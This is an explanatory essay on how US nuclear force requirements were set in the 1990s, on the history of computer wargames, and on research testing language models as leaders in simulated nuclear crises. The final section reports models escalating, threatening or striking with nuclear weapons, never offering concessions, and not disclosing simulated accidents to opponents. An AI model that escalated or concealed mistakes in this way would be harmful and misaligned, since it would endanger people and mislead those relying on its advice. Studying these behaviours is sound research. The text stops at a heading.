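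STRATCOM had other reasons for its choice. Clark and colleagues report that it analyzed dozens of forces against very different target lists and concluded that cheaper ones would lose useful options or, in some cases, fail to meet minimum requirements. Its preferred force cost only slightly more than the others under consideration. Option 1 may therefore have been a reasonable choice even though the scoring favored it.

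Accounts differ on how much STRATCOM influenced the 1994 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's first full review of nuclear policy after the Cold War. Kristensen writes that STRATCOM's preferred force "essentially" became national policy. Clark and colleagues say STRATCOM failed to get a seat on the review's steering body and its representatives felt ignored. The review chose a force with fewer submarines and bombers, partly to save money, and STRATCOM's commander told Defense Secretary William Perry that this force was minimally acceptable. The White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-30* (1994) approved 14 submarines instead of 18 and left open the option of keeping as few as 300 land-based missiles.

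The two accounts are easier to reconcile if principles are separated from numbers. The review kept all three kinds of launcher and the START II ceiling, as STRATCOM wanted, but did not give the command everything it asked for. Clark and colleagues wrote STRATCOM's official history, so they had little reason to invent a defeat for it.

### How 2,500 warheads became enough

By 1996 the Russian parliament had still not ratified START II. The treaty banned land-based missiles with several warheads, so Russia would have had to build more than 500 new single-warhead missiles to keep up with the United States. When Perry visited Moscow that October, the Russian defense minister said he favored a further treaty with lower limits. *U.S. Studies Further Cuts in Nuclear Warheads* (Smith, 1997) reports that Perry returned convinced that Washington should speed up its own review of deeper cuts.

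General Eugene Habiger, who now commanded STRATCOM, had gone with him. When Habiger returned, he ordered a study of forces with 2,000 to 3,000 warheads. His staff used the existing guidance and several imagined target lists for different future conditions, and outside experts reviewed the work. Habiger went through every target himself. By November the staff had found what Clark and colleagues describe as a floor, the number of warheads below which the United States could not carry out its guidance. STRATCOM recommended a limit of 2,000 to 2,500. In March 1997 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin met in Helsinki and adopted that range as the goal for START III.

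STRATCOM's white paper had already recommended this range in September, a month before Habiger ordered his study. The study may have checked an earlier calculation thoroughly, but the planners knew which range their colleagues had endorsed.

Accounts also disagree about whether this force could satisfy the guidance. According to the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Issues New Guidelines on U.S. Nuclear Weapons Doctrine*, General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Clinton in early 1997 that the United States could not cut to 2,000 to 2,500 warheads and still meet the objectives of Reagan's 1981 directive. Those objectives included being ready to fight and win a long nuclear war. The administration decided to rewrite the directive, and Clinton approved the new version in November.

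Shalikashvili may have been referring to Reagan's broad aims, while STRATCOM tested its force against the more detailed targeting instructions. Robert Bell, the White House official responsible for nuclear policy, pointed out that the warning relied on the assumption that the 1981 goals had ever been achievable. If they never were, even a much larger arsenal would not have met them. Clark and colleagues add that Habiger himself helped start the revision by remarking to Shalikashvili on how old the guidance was.

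The new directive dropped the aim of winning a long nuclear war, and analysis under it supported 2,000 to 2,500 warheads, according to the official summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Presidential Decision Directives*. The White House cited another Pentagon review when it confirmed the range in August 1998. Analysts had therefore found the same range sufficient under the less demanding guidance as STRATCOM had under the old. If STRATCOM was right the first time, the easier goals should have allowed a lower number, unless officials had replaced the dropped demand with another. The public documents do not include the target lists that would show whether they had.

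### Informed cuts or policy in disguise?

There is good evidence that the analysis made cuts easier. Smith noted that Clinton had been reluctant to overrule the military on nuclear forces, and talks on deeper cuts had essentially ended in 1994 when Pentagon officials decided that no more were warranted. By December 1996, when Shalikashvili asked Habiger to start thinking about limits below START II, Habiger's staff had already finished that work. Habiger could tell Clinton that he was comfortable with the new range. Without that assurance, Clinton would have had a harder time getting the agreement he wanted in March.

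STRATCOM also examined effects of arms cuts that warhead totals don't show. In a 1996 white paper, it warned that removing American missile silos would leave an attacker with fewer targets, which could make a first strike look easier. Hidden or stored warheads would also matter more as deployed forces shrank. An extra 200 warheads would add about 3 percent to a force of 6,000, but 20 percent to a force of 1,000. STRATCOM therefore wanted reliable information about Russia's whole stockpile before cutting much further. Clinton's 1998 directive had similar aims for START III, including data exchanges, inspections, and the monitored dismantling of 500 to 1,000 warheads.

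But the studies could not show that the United States needed a particular number of warheads, because people had already chosen the targets and damage goals. Kristensen argues that a credible deterrent could need far fewer weapons if the guidance were more precise and required less damage. He expected the number of Russian targets to fall below about 500 under START III. Even if 500 targets each needed a separate aimpoint, the Phoenix Study's example would require only 1,250 warheads, half of the proposed maximum. The rest would have to cover other countries, reserves, or requirements that the example left out.

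STRATCOM's search for new targets makes this concern more serious. Sun City Extended devoted 13 pages to conflicts with China, which the SIOP had not covered since 1982. STRATCOM failed to win more planning against China in the 1994 review but put China back in the SIOP in 1998. Planners had a reason to pay attention to China because it was modernizing its long-range nuclear forces. Still, whether to prepare a large attack on China was a political choice, and that choice affected how many warheads a later study would find necessary.

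Officials did not always describe the requirement in the same way. In Moscow, Perry said that the forces left after START II would be "more than needed to destroy any plausible target set". STRATCOM's Sun City study had treated that size of force as the level to defend. General Butler, who led STRATCOM when it wrote Sun City, later said he regretted losing an argument for a ceiling of 2,000 warheads before he retired. STRATCOM itself accepted that lower number by 1996, perhaps because Russia's forces were shrinking, but Butler had favored it several years earlier under the same presidential guidance.

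The evidence supports both views. The calculations gave negotiators useful warnings and a cautious president military backing for a cut. They also made choices about targets and acceptable damage look like fixed limits on how far he could go. In this case, the limit stopped being an obstacle once Clinton decided to change the guidance.

The analysis did less for disarmament than the Helsinki agreement had promised. Russia ratified START II in May 2000, but its parliament had attached conditions that the Clinton administration would not accept. The treaty, on which START III talks depended, never took effect. American policy was to stay near START I levels until START II took effect, even though STRATCOM had already found that a much smaller force would be enough.

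### After New START

Barack Obama was also seeking cuts when he signed a classified directive in June 2013 ordering the Pentagon to revise its targeting plan. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the directive opened the way to negotiated reductions in long-range, shorter-range and stored weapons.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. Any official study of how many warheads the United States needs without it may stay secret for years. Between 1995 and 2000, STRATCOM released heavily redacted versions of its studies from 1991 to 1996. It answered requests for later studies by saying it had no records. The detailed public evidence on how planners set the size of the force therefore still comes mainly from the 1990s.

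Planners then worked with warhead limits that presidents had agreed on or were considering. Without a treaty, the target list and damage goals have more influence on the number of warheads, because no agreed limit forces officials to reconsider the list or the goals when these require more warheads.

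## What can a what-if wargame show?

Planners use what-if wargames to explore how a plan would hold up while an enemy was attacking the bases, aircraft and headquarters it depends on, which the calculations that set the number of warheads do not show. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs defined the purpose of a war game as determining "a range of possible outcomes" from plausible planning factors, according to Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964). Nobody knows which simulated war a real one would resemble, so the most useful results are comparisons between the simulations.

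### An air war in 15-minute steps

American intelligence analysts used to estimate the effect of an air attack by listing what it would destroy, such as 80 percent of the enemy's bombers. These estimates left out timing, which matters because the bombers might have dropped their weapons before the attack reached their bases. In *Developments in Air Targeting*, a 1958 article for a CIA journal, Adams used this problem to explain the need for the Air Battle Model, a computer simulation of about three days of air war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

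Planners first entered each side's bases, aircraft, defenses, targets and flight plans. The program calculated what would happen to the American side during the next 15 minutes, did the same for the Soviet side, and moved the clock forward. In each step it moved the aircraft already in flight, calculated how many the defenses shot down, and launched new groups from bases that still had the fuel, weapons and runways needed. It then determined where each bomb exploded and calculated the damage, so a bomb that wrecked a runway in one step could prevent a takeoff in the next.

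The program used Monte Carlo simulation, so many outcomes depended partly on chance. These included which bombers the defenses shot down and whether a lost bomber's weapon still exploded where it fell. If a crew made a gross navigational error, the program picked a random target for it to attack.

Adams proposed four kinds of run:

| What the analysts change | What they can learn |
|---|---|
| They let only one side play | Whether its plan works even without interference |
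| Only the random numbers | How much of the result depends on luck |
| One input, such as bombing accuracy or warning time | Which assumptions matter most |
| The strategies or forces | Which does better under the same conditions |

Because the program could reuse a sequence of random numbers, analysts could pick out a lucky, a middling and an unlucky war, then replay each with better radar jamming to see the effect of the jamming without differences in luck. The spread of results mattered because a real war would happen only once. A planner might reasonably choose a plan whose likely result was slightly worse but whose worst result was much less bad.

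These tests could also guide intelligence work. If changing bomber speed by 30 percent made almost no difference to the outcome, analysts could stop refining their estimates of it.

Adams had high confidence only in comparisons, because he considered the inputs "of tenuous validity". For example, the destruction of the American air base at Thule in Greenland within hours was useful information only if it happened in most runs and under several different Soviet plans.

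### Cheap questions and expensive ones

By the mid-1960s the Air Force had STAGE (Simulation of Total Atomic Global Exchange), which simulated missiles as well as aircraft. *STAGE 64* (Abellon, Hansen and colleagues, 1965) describes its four programs. Planning teams for each side wrote a brief outline of every flight, and the Sortie Programmer filled in the routes, speeds, altitudes and landing bases. The Preprocessor checked the plans for errors and calculated everything that did not depend on chance, including fuel use and which defenses each aircraft might meet. The Simulator played out the exchange using random numbers. The Output Processor turned the record into tables showing, for example, aircraft lost and bases damaged in each period.

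This design made some what-if questions easy to test. Analysts could repeat a war with new random numbers without recalculating the fuel and routes. They could also use a switch to stop aircraft from evacuating threatened bases. Trying a new strategy took more work because people had to write new flight outlines. Abellon and colleagues reported that preparing plans took a significant part of the time needed for a game. They were developing a Plan Writer to choose the targets and write the outlines, but the project ended after its first quarter. QUICK, the plan generator described earlier, could both produce and simulate plans.

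Like QUICK, the Air Battle Model and STAGE could not represent a leader who rethought his strategy during the war. Their aircraft could make only simple changes, such as flying to another base when the first was out of action.

### Programs that played both sides

American officers had long played political-military games with a Red team, a Blue team and a control team that decided the results of battles. The human players could rethink their strategy, but the games were slow, and few were recorded well enough to repeat. Nobody could tell how the same crisis would have gone with a different person playing the president. In 1979 the Defense Department asked for new methods of analysis, and RAND proposed replacing some or all of the players with programs (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983, *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center*). One program made the Soviet Union's decisions and another made the American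 ones. Others decided how the remaining countries would react, calculated the results of combat, and kept the record.

*The Mark II Red and Blue Agent Control Systems* (Jones, LaCasse and LaCasse, 1983) describes how an interim version chose a move. The operator described the crisis using up to 780 entries, which ranged from each country's allegiance to the alert status of long-range nuclear forces. The program compared this description with situations analysts had written in advance and searched for the one that differed in the fewest entries, with particular attention to where the fighting was. Each stored situation came with a set of instructions, many in the form "if this is true, do that". Some instructions required a look-ahead, which ran the combat model forward to estimate whether a campaign would succeed.

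In one example, Soviet forces had invaded Iran and met American troops in the Zagros mountains. Red would mobilize the Warsaw Pact for a possible war in Europe if the United States had begun sending more than one division to Europe or had attacked Soviet naval forces outside the Indian Ocean area, or if the look-ahead showed that the invasion would miss its deadlines. If Red mobilized and American aircraft were attacking from Turkish bases, it would also bomb military airfields throughout Turkey. Otherwise it would continue the campaign in Iran and only send Turkey a warning about the bases. The analysts also wrote down their reasoning. They thought mobilizing would draw American reinforcements away from Iran without committing the Soviet Union to attack in Europe.

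RAND wrote two sets of instructions for Red. Ivan 1 represented a somewhat adventurous Soviet leadership, a plausible bad case. Ivan 2 represented the most likely case, a more cautious leadership that required better prospects before committing forces and had less confidence in its ability to control escalation. Analysts could play the same crisis with each Ivan. They could also return to any point in a game, change one or more variables, and follow the war from there.

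RAND designed the programs to make realistic mistakes. Red's look-ahead used Red's own picture of Blue, so an invasion that succeeded in the look-ahead could fail in the game. *Rand's Experience in Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Military-Political War Gaming* (Davis, 1984) describes a later version in which Red followed a war plan until the results fell outside set limits. Red then picked a tentative new plan and tested it in a game within the game, trying another if it failed and carrying it out if it succeeded.

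### Playing the war plan against an imagined attack

Planners also gamed the real American war plan, SIOP-62. In December 1960 General Thomas Power, who directed the planning staff, ordered a manual game and a computer game of the plan. The following August, before his staff had finished, the Navy sent over the results of its own game. Power considered its conclusions invalid because of its assumptions. He also complained that civilian organizations had seen secrets about the plan, so he stopped his staff's manual games and had the material destroyed. The Navy was confident that no secrets had leaked.

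Representatives of the Atlantic and Pacific commands, the Navy's allies, similarly complained that Power's staff assumed a high chance of success for Soviet forces and a low one for American forces. A game could not settle this dispute, because its result would depend on whose assumptions it used.

A more modest computer study was completed. It found that enemy attack was the most important cause of losses before launch, and that keeping more forces on alert increased the number of weapons delivered, though the direction of this effect was more certain than its size. According to Strategic Air Command, the study recommended using specific loss figures cautiously in future games and examining a wide range of situations.

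For later plans, the opponent was the Red Integrated Strategic Offensive Plan (RISOP), a hypothetical Soviet and later Russian attack. Kristensen reports in *The RISOP is Dead* that the Joint Staff and Strategic Air Command based it on the latest intelligence and updated it along with the SIOP. A Red Planning Board with members from all the services coordinated the work. Computer simulations then played the two plans against each other. Planners also used the RISOP to estimate how many American weapons would survive until launch, and to study communications, arms control and the continuity of government.

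Officially, the RISOP was one of many plausible attacks, not a judgment about Russia's most likely intentions. Kristensen suspects it was still the planners' best estimate, since they would have wanted to test the SIOP against the real threat. Either way, a SIOP that did well against this attack might do badly against another. Planners who revised the SIOP after playing it against the RISOP could fit it too closely to that one attack.

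Presidential briefings also covered the imagined attack. Thomas Reed, an aide to Ronald Reagan, thought it "absolutely essential" to educate the president about both the SIOP and the RISOP, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*. A president who sees only one detailed Soviet plan could easily mistake it for a forecast.

STRATCOM took over writing the RISOP in late 1996. The Red Planning Board stayed in place, partly to make sure STRATCOM did not "cook the books", in the words of a declassified briefing. The board did not change the RISOP after 1998, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs cancelled the RISOP in February 2005. STRATCOM continued to produce similar analysis, probably with a wider range of opponents.

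### When one assumption reverses the answer

Adams suggested varying the warning time in the Air Battle Model while keeping both sides' forces and plans the same. In an invented example of this kind of test, Plan A relies on 100 bombers with one bomb each, and 80 percent of those that take off in time reach their targets. Plan B relies on 60 missiles with one warhead each. The enemy destroys a fifth of the missiles in their silos, and 90 percent of the rest work.

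| Warning | Bombers that take off in time | Weapons delivered by plan A | Weapons delivered by plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 90 | 72 | 43 |
| 10 minutes | 30 | 24 | 43 |

Changing only the warning time reverses the ranking. The two plans are equal when 54 bombers take off in time. The game shows planners that the choice depends on how much warning they will get, but it can't predict that amount. They could look for better evidence about takeoff times, or choose plan B because it delivers the same number of weapons in both cases.

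Suppose the analysts now run the game 100 times, with the longer warning in 70 of the runs. Plan A will win about 70 times. That number comes from the analysts' choice of warning times, so it does not show that Plan A has a 70 percent chance of doing better in a real war. A simulated frequency can be a reasonable estimate when it rests on test data, as it might for a missile's reliability, but there are no test data on how much warning an enemy will give.

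Comparing plans is safer, provided that analysts test them under the same assumptions and then vary those assumptions. Davis and Winnefeld thought such sensitivity tests were often more important and more credible than the original result. Wargames can also expose inconsistencies. A plan that fails when the enemy does nothing needs repair, whatever the enemy intends. In Davis and Winnefeld's example, a shortage of one spare part limits the airlift of very large cargo, which a general comparison of forces would miss.

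Wargames are much weaker at predicting what an opponent will choose. In the Iran example, Red's move came from a rule that an American analyst had written. Rerunning the game would show what followed from the analyst's belief about Soviet leaders, but it could not test whether the belief was true. *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents* (Davis, 1989) found that the choice of Red strategy was critical to the results, yet most combat simulations left it hidden in their databases. RAND's approach had the advantage that other analysts could see and change the rule.

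People sometimes cite Admiral Chester Nimitz's experience as evidence for the opposite view. He said that prewar games had played out all the major events of the Pacific campaign in the Second World War except the kamikaze attacks. But Davis and Winnefeld point out that some of the games came close to what happened and others did not. In their view, the games helped Nimitz because they taught him how geography, each side's objectives and the limits of its forces would shape the war.

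### What RAND found difficult

Programs that imitate expert judgment usually take their rules from people who have done the job. RAND had no such people because, as Davis observed in 1984, no one had fought a nuclear war or a modern war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. The programs' performance was also hard to measure. In *Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Gaming and Simulation*, Davis (1988) still described the field as having no acknowledged experts or experimental data.

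The system needed thousands of rules, and the interim version often needed considerable human intervention. By 1984 an automated game could run, but Davis wrote that RAND did not yet have enough war plans or enough rules for national decisions. He thought it too early to claim that his team had managed the complexity of the problem. The rules would never cover every situation, so the programs warned the user when the rules gave only very general guidance.

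RAND wanted military analysts to be able to read the rules, so it wrote many of them in a programming language that resembled English. Readability conflicted with speed, and a faster language replaced the first one. Even then, Davis found that English-like programs could be clear line by line but hard to understand as a whole. An analyst who agreed with every rule might still be surprised by the simulated war that the rules produced together.

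Automated wargames were least developed in representing some of the most important features of a nuclear war. *Automated War Gaming as a Technique for Exploring Strategic Command and Control* (Davis, Stan and Bennett, 1983) offered only a preliminary concept for representing deception, confusion and governments that do not act as a single decision-maker. Putting people back into the game did not easily solve the problem. *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis* (Bennett and Davis, 1984) reported that learning to use humans and machines together had raised "very challenging issues".

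### Faster games and unexpected plans

The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is trying to automate the search for strategies. DARPA's *SCEPTER* describes a program in which software agents pursue goals without a script and look for surprising courses of action. The program simplifies trusted military models so that they run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than real time, with up to 10,000 agents. At those speeds, simulating a three-day war would take 3 to 26 seconds. Unlike the Air Battle Model, which tested plans that people had written, SCEPTER can propose plans that nobody had considered.

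A search this fast can also find plans that work only because the model is wrong. If a simplified model leaves out the radar covering a valley, the search will favor attacks through that valley. DARPA intends to check a few of the best plans in more detailed simulators and have people review them. A simulator that includes the radar would catch this error, but not an error that both models share, such as an assumption that the opponent will accept a conventional defeat without using nuclear weapons.

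The Air Force's WarMatrix connects existing wargames, simulations and databases with AI tools. Its first operational use was in a two-week wargame in Alexandria, Virginia, that ended on 27 March 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026). More than 150 people played more than six moves, each covering 24 hours of war. The Air Force says human judgment remains central to planning and to deciding the results. C4ISRNET's *US Air Force debuts operational AI wargame system* (2026) reports that the Air Force had earlier sought technology that could simulate wars 10,000 times faster than real time, but the Air Force does not claim in its release that WarMatrix reached this speed.

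The U.S. Air Force briefing *WarMatrix* describes wargaming software that lets players express a commander's intent in ordinary language and uses language models to assist with research, planning and analysis. A physics-based simulation checks whether orders are feasible and calculates the results of engagements. These checks could reject a flight that lacks the fuel to return, but they would not necessarily reveal that the software had misunderstood the commander. The roadmap also includes AI-generated courses of action and games in which people play against AI.

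The Air Force claims that WarMatrix cut the time needed to develop wargames and operations plans by 70 to 80 percent. If this applies to the 12 to 18 months that the briefing gives for a traditional wargame, developing one would now take roughly two and a half to five and a half months. That would ease the problem STAGE's users had with preparing plans and leave more time to try different assumptions. But the 70 to 80 percent figure is the Air Force's own, and it does not show that the games are more accurate.

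The Air Force also wants AI agents that can play against each other or against people, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Transform Its Wargames with AI*. Davis and Bracken (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling*, argue that AI should help players understand how adversaries might see a conflict, including adversaries who are uncertain or mistaken. This would be a sound use of AI if the software offered several possible opponents, as RAND did with its two Ivans. Players facing a single, fluent opponent might forget that it represents only one set of assumptions.

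### Can anyone validate a simulated nuclear war?

Validation means checking that a model is accurate enough for its intended use. Engineers can check parts of a nuclear wargame against data on reliability and accuracy from missile tests and data on blast from past nuclear tests. Programmers can confirm that the code follows the wargame's rules. But a model made of accurate parts can still be wrong about how a war would unfold, because that depends on decisions and breakdowns that no test has reproduced.

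Analysts can test a simulation of conventional war by entering the forces from a past campaign and comparing the result with what happened. They cannot do this for a nuclear exchange, because none has occurred. The attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki offer little evidence about retaliation or escalation, because Japan had no nuclear weapons.

No public evidence shows that anyone has validated the Air Battle Model, STAGE, RAND's system, SCEPTER or WarMatrix as a predictor of nuclear war. DARPA and the Air Force do not present their new systems as simulations of a nuclear exchange, and success in conventional games would not qualify them for that use. A plan's good performance in a second simulator is also weak evidence that it would work if both simulators use the same intelligence and the same theory of escalation. Analysts can still test whether a conclusion holds under many different assumptions,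 but this protects them only against errors in the assumptions they vary.

The interviews in which former Soviet officials described their fear of an American first strike eventually provided a partial check on American assumptions. The resulting 1995 study found that American analysts had underestimated this fear and exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness, according to *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009). RAND's interim system based both Ivans' look-aheads on a cautious, risk-averse United States, not one that might strike first, although Ivan 2's profile left some room for alarm about American intentions. Analysts could have rerun those games thousands of times without discovering how much Soviet officials feared a first strike.

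## How do language models behave in simulated nuclear crises?

RAND's analysts had to write the rules that their simulated Soviet leaders followed. A language model can play a leader without such rules. Given a description of the crisis, it picks an action and explains the choice in ordinary sentences. Researchers have run many simulated crises this way since 2023. The models have often escalated, but the rate at which they chose nuclear weapons has ranged from near zero to 100%, depending on the model, the question and the rules of the game.

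### Eight nations run by one model

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues simulated 14 days of relations between eight invented nations. One model played all eight nations in each run. The team tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes models follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. The simulation began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. Each day, every nation could send messages and choose up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade agreements to a nuclear attack. A separate model then described the consequences.

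All five models escalated, often in sudden, hard-to-predict ways. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Some of their written explanations were based on deterrence or the advantage of striking first. Rivera and colleagues warned that the wording of the models' instructions probably affected the results. Each model also faced only copies of itself, so the study could not show how it would respond to a calmer opponent.

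### Models and human experts

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models directly with people in *Human vs. Machine*, using a wargame that had no nuclear option. They recruited 214 people with experience in government, the military, intelligence or academic research, and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised an American president during a fictional crisis near Taiwan. The teams first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon against Chinese militia boats. The weapon then misfired and killed some of the crews, and the teams had to plan a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game by simulating whole teams of advisers, with 80 games for each setup.

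Players could choose from 21 actions over the two moves. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 matched the experts on 10, and GPT-4o on 9. But this comparison treats every action as equally important, and GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two models to fire at Chinese vessels and to let the new weapon work fully automatically.

The models were sometimes more aggressive than the experts and sometimes less. All three were more likely than the experts to order their forces to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closest to the experts' level of aggression when they first wrote a discussion between the advisers, and chose milder actions without it. Longer discussions made GPT-4o more aggressive than the experts. A researcher could therefore reach a different conclusion about the same model by changing how much it wrote before answering.

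The simulated advisers rarely disagreed, even when instructed to debate, and Lamparth and colleagues called the result a "farcical harmony". The team also tried describing every adviser as a strict pacifist, and then every adviser as an aggressive sociopath, but neither description made a statistically significant difference to the actions. This is a serious weakness for what-if wargaming, because an analyst who asked these models for two contrasting opponents, like RAND's two Ivans, might have received two that behaved the same way.

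### Can users reduce the escalation?

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested whether users without technical training could make a model more restrained. They repeated the eight-nation simulation from its peaceful starting point with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They ran each version 10 times and scored every action, from −2 for steps such as peace negotiations to 60 for nuclear escalation.

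The researchers changed the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. A low temperature makes the model's answers more predictable. They also tried adding fewer than 50 words to the instructions.

| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, original instructions | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
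| Temperature 1, with a summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | −8% |
| Temperature 1, told to balance goals against risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Temperature 1, told to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

With the de-escalation instruction, the nations still escalated over the 14 days, but less. Their average score on the last day was 6.5, compared with 11.1 in the original version. They also launched no nuclear attacks, but this is weaker evidence than the lower score because nuclear actions were already rare in the original version, averaging 0.08 per nation in each run, or about six across eight nations and ten runs.

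Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security work were premature. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that a user who wants restraint can get more of it. A user who wanted bold options could presumably change the instructions to get them. The experiment also did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a model that gave in to every demand could have scored well.

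Lowering the temperature makes a model's most likely answer even more likely, so it helps only if that answer is restrained. If a model usually recommends a strike, a lower temperature could make it do so more often.

### Three models in 21 crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more nuclear weapons and better technology, and the other had a much larger army.

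On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended move and privately chose its actual one. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each option had a number that the models could not see. Announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration was 125, a limited nuclear strike was 450, and all-out nuclear war was 1,000. A model won outright by gaining a five-point lead on a territory scale. Nuclear moves carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident, which raised the move by one to three steps.

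The table gives the share of each model's appearances in which it reached each level at least once:

| Model | Nuclear signal (125 or above) | Nuclear strike or a higher option (450 or above) | Threat to destroy cities or a higher option (850 or above) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

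Each model appeared only 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself. Gemini's 7 percent is therefore a single case, in which it deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2's 14 percent is two cases in which it picked lower options, numbered 725 and 950, and simulated accidents raised both to 1,000, which is all-out war.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of 21 games (95 percent). This may be slightly too high, because he counts every option numbered 450 or above. Options 850 and 950 are threats against cities, which a model could make before anyone had fired a nuclear weapon. He mentions three such cases. If they happened in separate games where nobody later fired a nuclear weapon, the true figure would be 17 of 21, still a large majority.

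### How the models explained their choices

Claude often threatened the enemy's cities but never attacked them. In one game it wrote that such a threat "demonstrates our resolve without actually using strategic weapons". GPT-5.2 chose a limited nuclear strike on the last turn of a dispute over minerals. It called nuclear use extremely dangerous but added that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Gemini threatened a full nuclear attack on population centers and wrote that "we either win together or perish together". All three usually discussed nuclear weapons as tools for achieving their goals, but GPT-5.2 also tried to confine its attacks to military targets.

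These explanations are easier to read than the rules in RAND's programs, but they are weaker evidence of why a move happened. RAND's rules directly produced the moves, whereas a language model can write a convincing reason that had little effect on its choice. Payne reduced this problem by making the models write their assessments and predictions before choosing a move, but they wrote the final explanation together with the decision.

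The models never used any of the eight options for making concessions. The mildest action they chose was returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times in about 650 decisions. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions invited the player responsible to tell its opponent, but no model explicitly did so, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate.

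Nuclear strikes and threats rarely made an opponent back down. After a move numbered 450 or above, the opponent de-escalated 14 or 18 percent of the time, depending on which of Payne's two counts one uses. This is evidence about how these models respond to one another, but it cannot show whether a real leader, who might die in the war, would do the same.

### Did deadlines cause the escalation?

GPT-5.2 escalated far more often in games with a deadline. In games without one, which could last 40 turns, it reached 450 in 17 percent of its appearances and lost every game against another model. In games with deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, it reached 450 every time and won 75 percent. Payne suggests that safety training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate but did not stop it when it faced certain defeat. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI, the model's developer, can confirm this.

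The games with deadlines also had different stories, some of which pushed the models toward nuclear weapons. In one, the instructions said that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered" because the government faced destruction. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's.

The dispute over minerals is better evidence for a deadline effect, because GPT-5.2 went nuclear in both of its games even though the description did not mention nuclear weapons. But the description also said that whoever held less territory at the deadline would lose everything. To isolate the effect of time pressure, a researcher would have to run the same story with and without the deadline.

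### Asking the same question five times

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, replaced long games with a large set of multiple-choice questions. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, and Scale AI, a company that also develops military decision software. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios. In 76 of them, a model advised one of the nine nuclear-armed states during a crisis. It could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The other 75 covered arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

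The researchers changed the country and added or removed sentences to produce 9,514 versions of the questions. Eight models answered each version five times, with the options in a random order, which gave about 380,000 answers.

In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM. Almost all of these answers recommended threats. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never did. Choosing at random among the five options would have produced a nuclear threat or nuclear use 40 percent of the time, a higher rate than any model's.

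The same model often changed its answer when asked again:

| Model | All five answers the same | Some answers nuclear, others not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |

Gemini gave the most consistent answers and was the model most likely to recommend no escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model. For 78 percent of DeepSeek's recommendations to use nuclear weapons, it also gave a non-nuclear answer to the same question at least once, so a user who asked only once could easily have received different advice.

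The country the adviser served affected the answers more than added wording about the threat did. Averaged across the models, 31 percent of answers were nuclear when the adviser served North Korea, 20 percent when it served Pakistan and 10 percent when it served the United States. These differences may reflect countries' real policies rather than prejudice. Pakistan's strategy, for example, includes the threat of early nuclear use against a conventional attack, and some models referred to countries' real policies in their answers. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. It made no statistically significant difference for the other five models.

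A model that was restrained in a crisis was not always cooperative elsewhere. Claude was among the least forceful models in the crisis scenarios, but it rejected arms control more often than five of the other seven models. When asked whether a country should try to acquire nuclear weapons, every model recommended against it at least 99 percent of the time. A crisis game alone would give a poor picture of how a model might advise a government on nuclear policy.

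### The effect of reasoning in Japanese

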